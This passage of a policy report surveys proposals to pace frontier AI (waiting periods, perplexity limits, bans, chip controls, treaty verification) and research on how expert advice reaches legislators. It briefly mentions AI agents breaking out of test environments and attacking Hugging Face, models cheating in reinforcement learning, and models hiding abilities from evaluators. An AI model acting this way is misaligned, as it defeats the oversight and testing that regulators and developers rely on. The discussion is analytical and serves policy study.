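- Congress should tighten controls on exports of chips and chip-making equipment.
- The US should use its talks with China to work on shared guidelines and verification.

IFP chose measures that would be cheap or useful even if the risks turned out to be small, and says it isn't arguing that automation justifies a slowdown today. Two other measures on its list would make it easier to power and build American data centres, on the theory that a bigger lead over China gives the US time to be careful, though a future government could just as easily use that lead to speed up development.

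### Amodei's waiting period

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and its benefits are large. He instead proposes a law with five elements, three of which extend the measures discussed in the last few sections: risk assessments whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally, compulsory testing with a government power to block, and outside evaluators inside the companies.

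The fourth element is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes one way to impose it, a period in which a model with "significantly greater capabilities" may not help to improve future frontier models. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days. The fifth element would pace the whole industry. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, describes it as a set of capability thresholds past which developers could not train or deploy models without matching gains in safety and security. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the plan as regulatory capture.

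A 60-day wait delays research by less than 60 days, because the company keeps working with its previous model. Suppose the old model lets researchers work at twice their unaided speed and the new one at 2.5 times. During the wait they do 120 days' worth of unaided work instead of 150. With the new model, they then need 12 days to make up the missing 30, so the delay is 12 days. If the new model multiplied their speed by ten, the delay would be 48 days. The rule therefore slows sudden leaps the most, and these are also the most worrying case.

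Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal with a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. In the model, over several generations of AI, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. In his first essay on pacing, in September, Amodei had written of gaining "even an extra year or two". The exact figures depend on a speculative model, but the reason for the shortfall is sound and doesn't depend on it.

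Anthropic has adopted the 14-day version as an experiment. It has also delayed training its next model from November to at least January, paused general releases of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve, and begun moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. The Straits Times attributes the gap between 14 days and 60 to commercial pressure. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, wants development to stop entirely and finds the offer absurdly small. Even if self-improving AI needed six more generations to become dangerous, six 14-day waits would total at most 84 days.

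If a law applied only to "significantly" better models, a company could avoid it by releasing its improvements in small steps. Anthropic's version lets staff use a new model for safety work during the wait. But a better method for finding a model's mistakes can also make the model more capable, so inspectors would have to decide whether research counted as safety work.

### Limits measured by perplexity

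OpenAI's leaders would rather base limits on measurements of the model than on waiting periods. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki, in an essay of 22 November, asked companies to agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and not to cross them until they understood and could monitor their models better.

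Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model gives every possible next token a probability, and its loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose it gave the three tokens of a short text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Using logarithms to base 2:

loss = (1 + 2 + 3) / 3 = 2

perplexity = 2^2 = 4

On average the model was as uncertain as someone guessing among four equally likely tokens. Perfect prediction would give a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. Better models have lower scores, because predicting the last line of a proof, for example, is easier for a model that can follow the argument.

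Stanciuc reports that in the scores OpenAI published, GPT-3.5 is at about 0.99 and the company's latest models are below 0.8. Perplexity can't go below 1, so these figures must be its logarithm, the loss, which fits the description in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. A METR employee quoted there thinks the measure is much better for this purpose than training compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. A limit on loss would account for those efficiency gains where they improve prediction.

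On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman widened the proposal. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the limits would rise over time, but companies would have to show adequate safeguards before each increase. Pachocki had not said where the first limit should be, and a company can promise to respect an unspecified limit without having to change what it does.

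Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied within days. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but raised three objections to a limit based on loss:

- It misses much of what makes models capable, since it measures only the first stage of training and ignores reinforcement learning.
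- Companies could easily game it.
- It would push them towards more reinforcement learning, where progress wouldn't count against the limit.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov found that benchmark scores of open-weight models with the same perplexity still rose about 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall, with a 95% range of 35% to 75%. If the same held for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure the result applies to those companies, and a company facing a cap would put more effort into everything the cap left out.

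Pachocki's phrase "and other measurements" partly answers Kaplan's first objection, since a limit could combine loss with tests of the finished model. The third objection is harder to answer, because reinforcement learning rewards results and a model can learn to get them by cheating. A badly designed limit might therefore steer companies towards models that are harder to trust.

### Bans on superintelligence

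Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026).

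Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that the act would cover AI that already exists. The objection must concern the precursor traits, because "superintelligence" usually means AI that beats people at virtually everything, and no current system does. Whether a trait covers existing systems depends on its wording. A ban on any AI able to break out of a test environment would cover the agents that attacked Hugging Face. A ban on AI that speeds up AI research would cover the models METR studied at Anthropic. Anthropic's engineers already ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. A ban on AI that develops its own successor with no human help would not yet cover any system.

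Supporters of a ban can reply that it has to catch systems early, since a law that applies only once a superintelligence exists may come too late. That is a good reason to cover precursors, but a weaker reason to define them by traits that ordinary coding assistants share, because a law that treats a popular product as a forbidden weapon is unlikely to last. In November Casar called a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement alone, a priority for the next Congress. That would reduce the problem, but legislators would still have to say how much human involvement makes the process lawful. For example, they would have to decide whether a human is still in charge when one engineer approves each of an AI's thousand daily experiments without reading them.

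In Britain the campaign group ControlAI, which also briefs legislators, has drafted a private member's bill to ban superintelligence. An individual MP or peer introduces such a bill, and few become law without the government's support. ControlAI faces the same choice between a definition that applies too late and one that covers existing products. As the AI minister has pointed out, Britain lacks the data centres to train a superintelligence, so a British ban would matter mostly as a signal to other countries.

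### Chip controls and treaties

A country can slow only the developers it has power over. Amodei wants to combine domestic rules with export controls, so that American companies can be careful without Chinese ones overtaking them. IFP estimates that the US has about ten times as much AI computing power as China and leads by about eight months in model capabilities. If Gould and Bostock are right, a 60-day waiting period would cut that lead roughly in half.

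IFP estimates that the US and its allies make 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China. Their advantage in computing power available to use is smaller because the US has approved some chip sales to China, smugglers evade export controls, foreign factories may be making chips for Chinese front companies, and Chinese developers rent American chips in other countries. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 restricts such rentals by requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026). The Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to rented American chips, unnamed sources told The Business Times in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown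 threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026).

Amodei also supports three bills on chip controls, listed in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The MATCH Act would extend controls on chip-making machines to all of China, AI OVERWATCH would write existing chip restrictions into statute, and the Chip Security Act would require chips to report their location. IFP thinks controls, together with action against distillation and theft, could at best lengthen the American lead to more than two years.

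Governments can impose export controls quickly because they don't need the rival's consent, but the controls are a poor basis for trust. China has little reason to sign an agreement that would keep it in second place. IFP sees the US lead as leverage in negotiations, which is plausible as long as the US offers something in return. There has been some cooperation already. American and Chinese companies signed voluntary safety commitments at the Seoul summit in 2024, and Amodei praises White House steps towards an incident hotline with China.

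Belfield proposes a more formal arrangement modelled on nuclear treaties. An international agency would inspect countries' systems for regulating frontier AI and certify those that met a common standard. Under a separate treaty, countries without a certificate could not import advanced chips, which would in practice limit who could build frontier models. The threat would work well against a country that has to buy its chips, but less well against one that is learning to make them. The British Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also says an international convention may prove necessary. Britain could host the talks, but the convention would achieve little unless the US and China joined.

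### How one state could check another

If two countries promised that for one year neither would train a model with more than 10^27 operations, each would need to check the other's computing power in several steps.

The first step in verifying an agreement is to count the chips. Sales records show roughly how many a country has bought, and satellite and infrared images can reveal large data centres. Inspectors compare the total with what the country has declared. At the declared sites, they could install meters that record power use and similar signals, and software would use the readings to infer whether the chips are training a model or serving customers. They could also re-run a random sample of jobs on a computer to check whether the results match what the operator reported. For material too secret to show foreign inspectors, IFP describes an AI inspector that both sides trust. It would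 read the files, report only whether the country being inspected had kept the agreement, and then have its memory wiped.

The re-running step can work well even with a small sample. If 50 of the 10,000 jobs at a site are part of a forbidden training run, re-running 100 at random gives about a 40% chance of catching at least one. Re-running 500 raises that to about 92%.

But sampling can't detect anything at a site that inspectors don't know about. If a country owns three million chips and the count is wrong by 10%, it could be hiding 300,000. At the working speed used in the section on thresholds, those chips would perform 10^27 operations in about 97 days. IFP also notes that training may become ten times more efficient each year. A model that needs 10^27 operations now might need only 10^26 next year, and 30,000 hidden chips, 1% of the total, could train it in the same time.

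Meters may also fail to distinguish training from customer use, because a model's attempts at tasks during reinforcement learning can look from outside like answers to customers. The operator also has a strong incentive to tamper with the meters. IFP therefore wants prize competitions in which teams try to break a mock agreement without getting caught. It says that, by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people in the world work on this kind of verification, and that none of the methods is mature.

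The US has built technology to verify a treaty before, when its military research agency's Project Vela developed ways to check Soviet compliance with the 1963 ban on most nuclear tests. But instruments in another country can detect a nuclear explosion, while a data centre running a forbidden training run can look like any other busy data centre.

A cap on operations is also the easiest limit to verify. Inspectors enforcing a waiting period would have to know what a model was working on, as well as whether it was running. Enforcing a perplexity limit would require them to test the model, and a developer could give them a weaker one. A ban on dangerous abilities would need reliable tests for abilities that a developer, or perhaps the model, might try to hide. Governments that wanted a dependable agreement today would probably have to rely on large-scale inspections or shut down whole data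 centres. IFP warns that without better tools, "pacing" could become "a euphemism for pausing".

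## How expert information reaches legislators

Most legislators have little time to study these proposals before deciding which become law. For *Perspectives of California Legislators on Institutional Barriers and Facilitators* (2023), Ashtari, Abbasi and Barnert interviewed 24 people in and around the state legislature about how research gets into health policy. One said that a single hearing could cover 25 to 30 bills. Interviewees also said that academics answer questions more slowly than lobbyists do. A research staffer with no scientific background called lobbyists "really helpful" because staff don't use research they can't digest. A long, careful report on AI can easily have less influence on legislators than a lobbyist's prompt answer.

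### Three kinds of influence

The sociologist Carol Weiss pointed out in *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (1979) that people mean very different things when they say policymakers "used" research. Three of these meanings matter most for reports on AI.

| Kind of influence | What happens | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct use | A proposal, or its wording, goes into a bill | Compare the texts and their dates |
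| Change in understanding | Legislators gradually come to see a problem differently | Ask them before and after, ideally with a comparison group |
| Justification | Someone who has already decided cites research in support | Check whether the decision came before the research |

Expert influence is easiest to see when legislators use expert material directly. California's legislators included a sentence on incident reporting in SB 53 nearly identical to one in the expert report. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel drafted an amendment with input from the campaign group ControlAI, according to a post on the Effective Altruism Forum co-written by lgonza. The amendment would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Sobel tabled it in March 2026 with eleven co-sponsors from three parties, but by early May the Commons had not considered it. The government's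 own amendment to the same bill followed in October, but the timing doesn't show that Sobel's influenced it.

A change in understanding is much harder to trace. When members of a congressional subcommittee discussed AI in April 2026, the conversation "took a turn toward the existential", according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Min, 2026). Some of their worries may have come from expert reports, but they could also have come from the news, constituents or their own use of chatbots. Weiss thought research most often reaches policymakers by gradually changing how they understand an issue, and warned that bad research spreads this way as well as good.

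Legislators and campaigners can also use expert reports to justify positions they already hold. A minister who had already decided against an AI bill could quote the *International AI Safety Report* on the danger of acting too early, and a campaigner for the bill could quote the same passage on the danger of waiting, without either having learned anything from it. One person interviewed by Ashtari and colleagues thought that staff who don't plan to stay long may check only whether a source "reinforces your position". Justification still has value because a legislator often needs a credible source to persuade colleagues. One report can also have several kinds of influence. SB 53 probably involved both direct use and justification, since its sponsor had tried to regulate frontier models before Governor Newsom asked for expert advice.

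### Policy windows and epistemic communities

The political scientist John Kingdon asked why governments suddenly take up some subjects and ignore others. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), based on interviews about American health and transport policy, Kingdon described three "streams" that develop largely separately: the problems that officials notice, the proposals that specialists work on, and political events such as elections and shifts in public mood. A policy window opens when a new problem or a political change lets somebody bring the three together, and it may close quickly. Kingdon called the people who wait for such a moment with a proposal ready "policy entrepreneurs".

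On this theory, a good report on AI would change little if it came out in a quiet month, but legislators might take up its proposals after an accident or a change of government. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 seems to have opened such a window. Senator Josh Hawley sent a letter asking 16 questions about the attack and OpenAI's response, and Senator Bernie Sanders planned a bill and a bipartisan briefing, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

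A policy window may also favor some proposals over others. In *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, which predates the incidents of 2026, Schiff studied how AI got onto the US policy agenda. Policymakers paid minimal attention to events that highlighted social and ethical harm, compared with economic and geopolitical ones, and experts dominated the proposed solutions. If policymakers still have these priorities, a cyberattack will open a policy window more easily than a biased hiring tool will.

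In a 1992 article in the journal *International Organization*, the political scientist Peter Haas defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise who share values, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy project. He argued that governments turn to these experts when they face technical uncertainty, and that the experts' influence lasts if they take up official posts. Haas had earlier studied pollution in the Mediterranean, where the governments that gave ecologists and marine scientists the most authority became the strongest supporters of controls.

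Haas's theory predicts that a report on AI will have influence if its authors agree with one another and have allies inside government. AI experts as a whole don't meet his definition of an epistemic community, since even the senior advisers to the *International AI Safety Report* disagree sharply. A smaller network fits better, because the Californian and international reports shared several contributors and a co-author of Carnegie's report on SB 53 now works for the state.

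The two theories make different predictions about what happens when well-connected authors publish a unanimous report while few people are worried about AI. Haas would expect the report to shape policy anyway, while Kingdon would expect it to have little effect until some event drew attention to the issue. The years since 2023 have been too eventful to test this.

### An experiment with 7,300 legislative offices

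Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, tested what makes legislators pay attention to AI policy. In late 2021 they worked with an AI think tank to email the offices of all the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the US. Chance determined which of six versions each office received. The versions combined three kinds of content with two ways of framing the subject:

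- The content was a narrative, expert information with fact sheets, or just some background on the think tank. The last of these was the control.
- The frame emphasised either technological competition or the ethical implications of AI.

Schiff and Schiff write that one narrative in their study was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition, and another was about the growing competition between the US and China. The researchers measured whether anyone in the office clicked on the links, and whether anyone registered for or attended a December webinar.

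Compared with the control, expert information raised engagement by 28% and narratives raised it by 34%. The gap is too small to show that narratives work better, but it is surprising that they did as well as facts on such a technical subject. The ethical and competitive frames did equally well. Offices in states with little experience of AI policy engaged more, as did those in well-resourced legislatures, although the legislatures with the fewest staff probably need outside information most.

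The increases of 28% and 34% are relative to the control group, and few people respond to such emails. In March 2021, Purtle, Nelson and colleagues emailed 6,509 state legislators about child abuse and other childhood adversity for *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data* (2022). They found that 18.7% viewed the email, 3.2% clicked through to the policy brief, and 16 people, or about 0.3%, asked for a consultation.

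If 3% of the control group in the AI experiment engaged, expert information would raise the rate to about 3.8% and narratives to 4.0%. In a group of 2,400 offices, that is about 20 extra offices for expert information and 24 for narratives. The real rate may have been different, since the webinar gave offices another way to engage, but a rise of a third is much less impressive when the starting rate is low.

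Engagement also doesn't show how a legislator will vote. The person who clicks may be an aide, or a legislator who wants to know what the other side is saying. Even a persuaded legislator may not be free to act on the information. In California, the people Ashtari and colleagues interviewed said party leaders pressured members to vote with the party and could cut their office funding if they refused. The experiment also took place when legislators probably had fewer fixed views on AI than they do now. States considered more than 150 pieces of legislation on AI and algorithms between 2019 and 2022, according to *How new issues become polarized* (2026), but ChatGPT did not come out until November 2022.

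The result for narratives may not apply to every story. In a series of email trials about substance use, legislators' offices clicked on a fact sheet more often when the sender told a personal story, according to Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention*. When the sender told someone else's story, offices were less likely to open the email, reply or click. The Williams story was also someone else's, so the two sets of results don't fit together well. An AI researcher who wants to use a story should probably start with what they have seen in their own work.

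### From clicks to public statements

In *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*, Scott, Collier and colleagues (2023) tried a more intensive method, called SCOPE, during the COVID-19 pandemic. They randomly assigned 3,034 offices of state legislators on health committees to receive it and 1,016 to receive nothing. Over about a year, the first group got up to 75 emails, each from a researcher and with a link to a short summary of evidence, usually on a subject legislative staff had been asking about. Recipients could write back to the researcher, and each mailing led on average to two meaningful exchanges, such as a request for a meeting.

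Scott and colleagues then searched the legislators' social media posts about COVID-19 for some 200 phrases, such as "data shows" and "evidence-based". Legislators in the SCOPE group wrote 24% more posts with such phrases (95% range 4% to 48%). This came to an estimated 789 extra posts, or about one for every four offices over 16 months.

The trial is stronger evidence than a count of clicks, because posting is a small public step for a legislator. But the researchers did not check whether the posts described the research correctly, and a legislator can write "data shows" and still make a false claim. Legislators in the SCOPE group also wrote fewer posts about creating or sharing new knowledge. The abstract gives the drop as 31%, but the ratio in the results is 0.31, which means a 69% drop. Perhaps they felt that they already had enough research. The control group received no emails, so the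 trial can't show whether the contact with researchers mattered or whether any 75 emails would have had the same effect.

In an interview with the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, Adam Zelizer described briefing about 75 legislators in a Southern state on real bills. Each heard about four bills, picked at random from 16, so Zelizer could test whether a briefing made legislators more likely to support a bill. Scott and colleagues cite an experiment of this kind in which a non-partisan technical briefing made legislators 60% more likely to support a bill.

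That is a much larger effect on a much more important outcome. However, Zelizer was working for a caucus, a group of legislators with a shared interest, so they had some reason to trust the briefing. A stranger's report on loss of control might have less effect, particularly if a party leader had already taken a position. Nobody seems to have run the same experiment on frontier AI bills. Running it would be a good use of a think tank's time, since it would need only one legislature and a few dozen willing members.

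### Party differences in the use of research

Purtle and colleagues also tested whether economic evidence makes research more appealing. They randomly assigned the 50 states to three groups. Legislators in the first group received figures for their own state on childhood adversity and its cost to public services. The second group received the state figures without the costs, and the control group received national figures, also without costs.

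| Share who viewed the first email | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| State figures and costs | 22.8% | 28.4% | 17.4% |
| National figures, no costs | 18.5% | 19.3% | 17.8% |

Economic evidence seems to have attracted Democrats and made no difference to Republicans. This is surprising because Republican legislators had put more weight on economic evidence in earlier surveys. The emails that included costs did not lead to more clicks on the policy brief or more requests for advice in either party.

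The finding is less certain than it appears from the percentages. All the legislators in a state received the same version, and colleagues in one state tend to behave alike, so the trial had 50 independent units instead of 6,509. When the researchers allowed for this, the overall effect on views was no longer statistically significant. They calculated that the trial could reliably detect only an effect that multiplied the odds by more than six. The trial showed more reliably that Democrats were more likely than Republicans to view the email and click through, whichever version they received. In the AI experiment, by contrast, Schiff and Schiff found that the ethical frame was as engaging as the economic one regardless of party.

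The parties differ more in how often their official documents cite science. In *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy*, Furnas, LaPira and Wang examined 49,345 reports and hearing documents from congressional committees and 191,118 documents from 121 think tanks with a clear political leaning. Documents from Democratic-controlled committees were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite science as those from Republican-controlled committees. Left-leaning think tanks were more than five times as likely to cite science as right-leaning ones.

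Committees work on different subjects, so a simple comparison between them could mislead. Furnas and colleagues therefore also looked at what happened when control of the same committee changed. A switch from Republicans to Democrats brought an average of 196 extra citations in the next two-year term. They also surveyed about 3,500 congressional staff, officials, lobbyists and others in politics. In the survey, 96% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans at least partly trusted scientists to produce unbiased and accurate knowledge. This difference in trust may explain some of the gap in citations. The gap may also exist because scientists, who are mostly Democrats, study questions that interest Democratic politicians more.

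The parties also cite different research. In a later study, *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, Furnas and Wang (2026) found that only 6.70% of the papers cited by either side were cited by both. The share expected by chance was 14.08%, which they estimated by shuffling the party labels while keeping the number of citations the same. Differences in subject do not fully explain the gap. Two think-tank documents on the minimum wage, one from each side, cited 62 papers between them but had only one in common. The left-leaning document cited work on who gains from a higher wage, and the right-leaning one cited work on lost jobs.

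In computer science, the overlap between the scientific papers the two parties cited was only 20–25% of what chance would produce, compared with about half in economics. This is discouraging for experts who hope their AI reports will give both parties a common set of facts. But the data ends with the Congress that sat until January 2021, so it includes almost nothing on frontier AI. It also covers citations of scientific papers, whereas many of the expert reports on AI come from think tanks, companies and government advisers.

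Citations are an imperfect measure of influence too. Research may slowly change a legislator's understanding without being cited, and legislators may cite a lot of it to support a position they already hold. Hearing documents also include witness statements. Ashtari and colleagues report that committee chairs in California choose the experts who testify, and one interviewee complained that chairs "stack the testimony" in favour of what they want. If chairs in Congress do the same, some citations reflect the chair's choice of witness more than anything committee members read.

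Another problem is that committees often cite old papers. Papers cited by only one party's committees were about eight years old on average when they appeared in a committee document, and those cited by both parties tend to be older still. A paper on AI from eight years ago would predate GPT-2. Scientific assessments like the *International AI Safety Report* may help, because they collect recent findings in a form that a committee can cite straight away.

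Think-tank documents may get more attention if they cite research that both sides accept. Furnas and Wang found that documents citing such papers received 36.9% more citations from other policy documents, and the difference was 65% among right-leaning think tanks. They call this a correlation. Better writers may both choose better sources and get more attention.

### ControlAI's briefings

Some campaigners talk to legislators directly rather than relying on reports. ControlAI, which wants a ban on superintelligence, has done this in Britain, in work led by Leticia García Martínez. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) describes briefing over 70 parliamentarians between late 2024 and mid-May 2025, including members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on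 the Threat from AI* reports a total of 140 introductory briefings by February 2026, 14 of them only with staff.

At these meetings, ControlAI asks politicians to support a short statement. The statement mentions the risk of extinction, describes superintelligence as a threat to national and global security, and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. It does not mention a ban. Staff and MPs who saw an early version predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". According to lgonza's post, more than 100 parliamentarians had signed by February 2026 and 125 by 5 May, and the success rate was about 48.5% among politicians who did not support the campaign before their meeting.

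These are the campaign's own figures, and there is no control group. The post declares a potential conflict of interest, since it was written by members of an organisation that works with ControlAI and was founded by some of ControlAI's staff. The success rate can't show how many politicians the briefings persuaded. Those who agree to a meeting about AI are probably more worried than those who ignore the invitation, and some might have signed after an email alone. García Martínez also acknowledges that deepfakes and the visible pace of AI development have made the subject more pressing, which would have affected politicians who never met the campaign.

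The post compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. Zero Hour, which promotes a climate and nature bill, won the support of 246 parliamentarians in about five and a half years, or around 45 a year, while ControlAI gained 125 in 16 months. This suggests that ControlAI wins support unusually fast, especially as it started with no contacts in Parliament. But the other campaigns are a poor control group because they asked for different things at different times.

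ControlAI could get better evidence quite cheaply by running a randomised experiment. It could list 400 parliamentarians it had not yet approached, invite a random 200 of them to a briefing, and compare how many in each half had signed the statement, asked a question about AI or spoken in a debate after six months. It would have to count everyone it invited, including those who never replied, or the invited group would again be skewed towards people who were already interested. Some of the invited half would talk to colleagues in the other half, so the experiment would probably understate the briefing's effect.

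The briefings seem to change what some politicians know. García Martínez reports that many were very surprised to learn that no engineer programs an AI system to deceive people or resist shutdown. This is the gradual change in understanding that Weiss described, though nobody has tested how long it lasts. García Martínez also found that a politician's background mattered more than party, which is encouraging after the American citation studies. One politician interrupted a briefing to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" The campaign had presented a problem without a proposal, a difficulty Kingdon would have recognised. García Martínez now brings up practical steps earlier in briefings.

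ControlAI has since repeated the method in Canada. Ishual, who runs the Canadian campaign, reports in *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!* (2026) that it has briefed over 135 lawmakers since July 2025 and has more than 40 public supporters. These figures support the idea that the British results didn't depend on one unusually good team, but they come from the campaign itself.

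Signed appeals have not yet led to a law. On 8 September 2026 Sobel introduced a bill to ban the development and use of superintelligence, and three days later more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it. The group included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). The government replied that the bill was not the right approach.

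Ministers largely control what becomes law in Britain, but ControlAI has mostly met backbenchers. lgonza's post uses official records from October 2024 to December 2025 to count at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with the industry and its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. The authors accept that ministers have good reasons to meet companies. But if this difference in access matters, 125 signatures from other parliamentarians may have less influence than they appear to, at least until an accident or an election makes ministers look for a new policy.

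## California: from a vetoed bill to an expert report to a law

In California, as in Britain, the executive was a bigger obstacle than the legislature. The legislature passed a strict bill on frontier AI, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He then asked for an expert report, and exactly a year after the veto he signed a milder bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener. Readers can use the public record to trace individual sentences from the report into the law, but it is much weaker evidence of why Newsom signed.

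### SB 1047 and the veto

Wiener's first bill, SB 1047, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for a hearing on 16 July 2025, summarises the bill's requirements. Before training a model, a developer would have needed a safety protocol, protection against theft and the ability to shut the whole system down. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm and take reasonable steps to prevent it. The bill would have barred the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. An outside auditor would have checked compliance, and a new Board of Frontier Models would have kept the rules up to date. Companies that rent out computing power would also have had to check whether a customer meant to train a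 covered model.

Fines could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for repeat offences. For a model with a $500 million computing bill, that is $50 million for the first offence and $150 million for later ones. SB 53, the bill Newsom eventually signed, caps fines at $1 million per violation.

Newsom made three main objections in the veto message. SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, although small specialised ones might be just as dangerous. Its requirements did not depend on whether people would use a system in a high-risk setting. It was also not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". Newsom still agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted".

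Newsom may have had other reasons for the veto besides those he gave publicly. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* describes SB 1047 as the top target of Silicon Valley's lobbyists that year and says it alarmed prominent California politicians, including Nancy Pelosi.

### The working group and its eight principles

According to *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a September 2025 press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, the working group's task was to produce "an empirical, science-based trajectory analysis of frontier models". Newsom had used almost the same wording in his third objection, where he said such an analysis was missing, and he had asked the group to provide it.

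The group's draft is dated 18 March 2025. Its 24 named reviewers included Yoshua Bengio, Arvind Narayanan and Janet Napolitano, a former US homeland security secretary. The group also invited comments from other disciplines and industry. Some commenters warned that qualified outside evaluators were scarce, had no agreed standards to use, and struggled to get access to models.

The final report came out on 17 June and included evidence that had appeared since the March draft. In April, OpenAI had written that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. In May, Anthropic had put extra safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Bommasani and colleagues concluded that the evidence on biological weapons and loss of control had grown even since March.

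Their eight principles, in shortened form, are:

1. Targeted rules should balance AI's benefits against its material risks.
2. Policy should draw on many kinds of evidence.
3. Early design choices matter because they shape what is possible later.
4. A transparent supply of evidence can protect consumers and reward companies with good safety practices.
5. Greater transparency can improve accountability, competition and public trust.
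6. Whistleblower protection, outside evaluation and public information are key ways to increase transparency.
7. Incident reporting lets governments monitor harm after a model's release.
8. Thresholds should suit the purpose of the rule and be easy to change.

Most of this is too general to enforce, and the authors argued neither for nor against any bill. They were more specific in the body of the report, where they supported a legal "safe harbor" for independent researchers who test models. They took no side on some disputed points. For example, they wrote that protecting contractors as whistleblowers would improve accountability but cost more, and left the choice to legislators.

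### What legislators copied

Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, ten weeks before the draft report. The bill initially dealt with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster called CalCompute, and the Senate passed it 37–0 before Wiener added disclosure duties. On 8 July, three weeks after the final report, he amended it to require safety protocols, a public report for each new model, and incident reporting.

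The bill's opening findings repeat five of the eight principles almost word for word. In the sixth principle, Bommasani and colleagues named "whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations, and public-facing information sharing" as key instruments. The July bill has the same sentence but omits third-party evaluations.

The bill's findings also omitted a caveat. Bommasani and colleagues, summarising the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, wrote that there was "unclear but growing evidence" of AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. The findings refer only to "growing evidence" of these dangers. Supporters of the bill kept the word "unclear" when they quoted the passage in their letter to the committee.

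Committee staff also quoted the international report's passage on the evidence dilemma on the first page of the July analysis, in reply to critics who thought there was too little evidence to regulate. The quotation was fair, since it included the warning that early measures might prove unnecessary. But the staff were using a scientific assessment that recommends no policy to support a particular bill.

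### Four amendments and their sources

At the July hearing, Wiener agreed to further amendments. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection presented them as adding more of the working group's recommendations, but the staff's own explanations show that the amendments came only partly from those recommendations.

The clause on capability thresholds has the longest history. Google reported in a model card that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early warning threshold for help with cyberattacks. Bommasani and colleagues cited this as evidence that the risk was growing. Committee staff then quoted their report, noted that developers everywhere used such thresholds, and proposed that the law require large developers to publish theirs. The staff came up with this requirement themselves, as the passage they quoted doesn't recommend it. It was a sensible idea and stayed in the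 final act.

The requirement to report imminent danger within 24 hours came from comparing the California bill with New York's RAISE Act, which had a much shorter reporting deadline. Staff also doubted that the attorney general was the right person to contact in an emergency.

The $100 million annual revenue test came from Anthropic, which had used the figure in its transparency proposal nine days before the hearing. Staff justified the test by citing doubts in the working group's report about relying on computing power alone, but did not mention that the report also warns against generic company thresholds.

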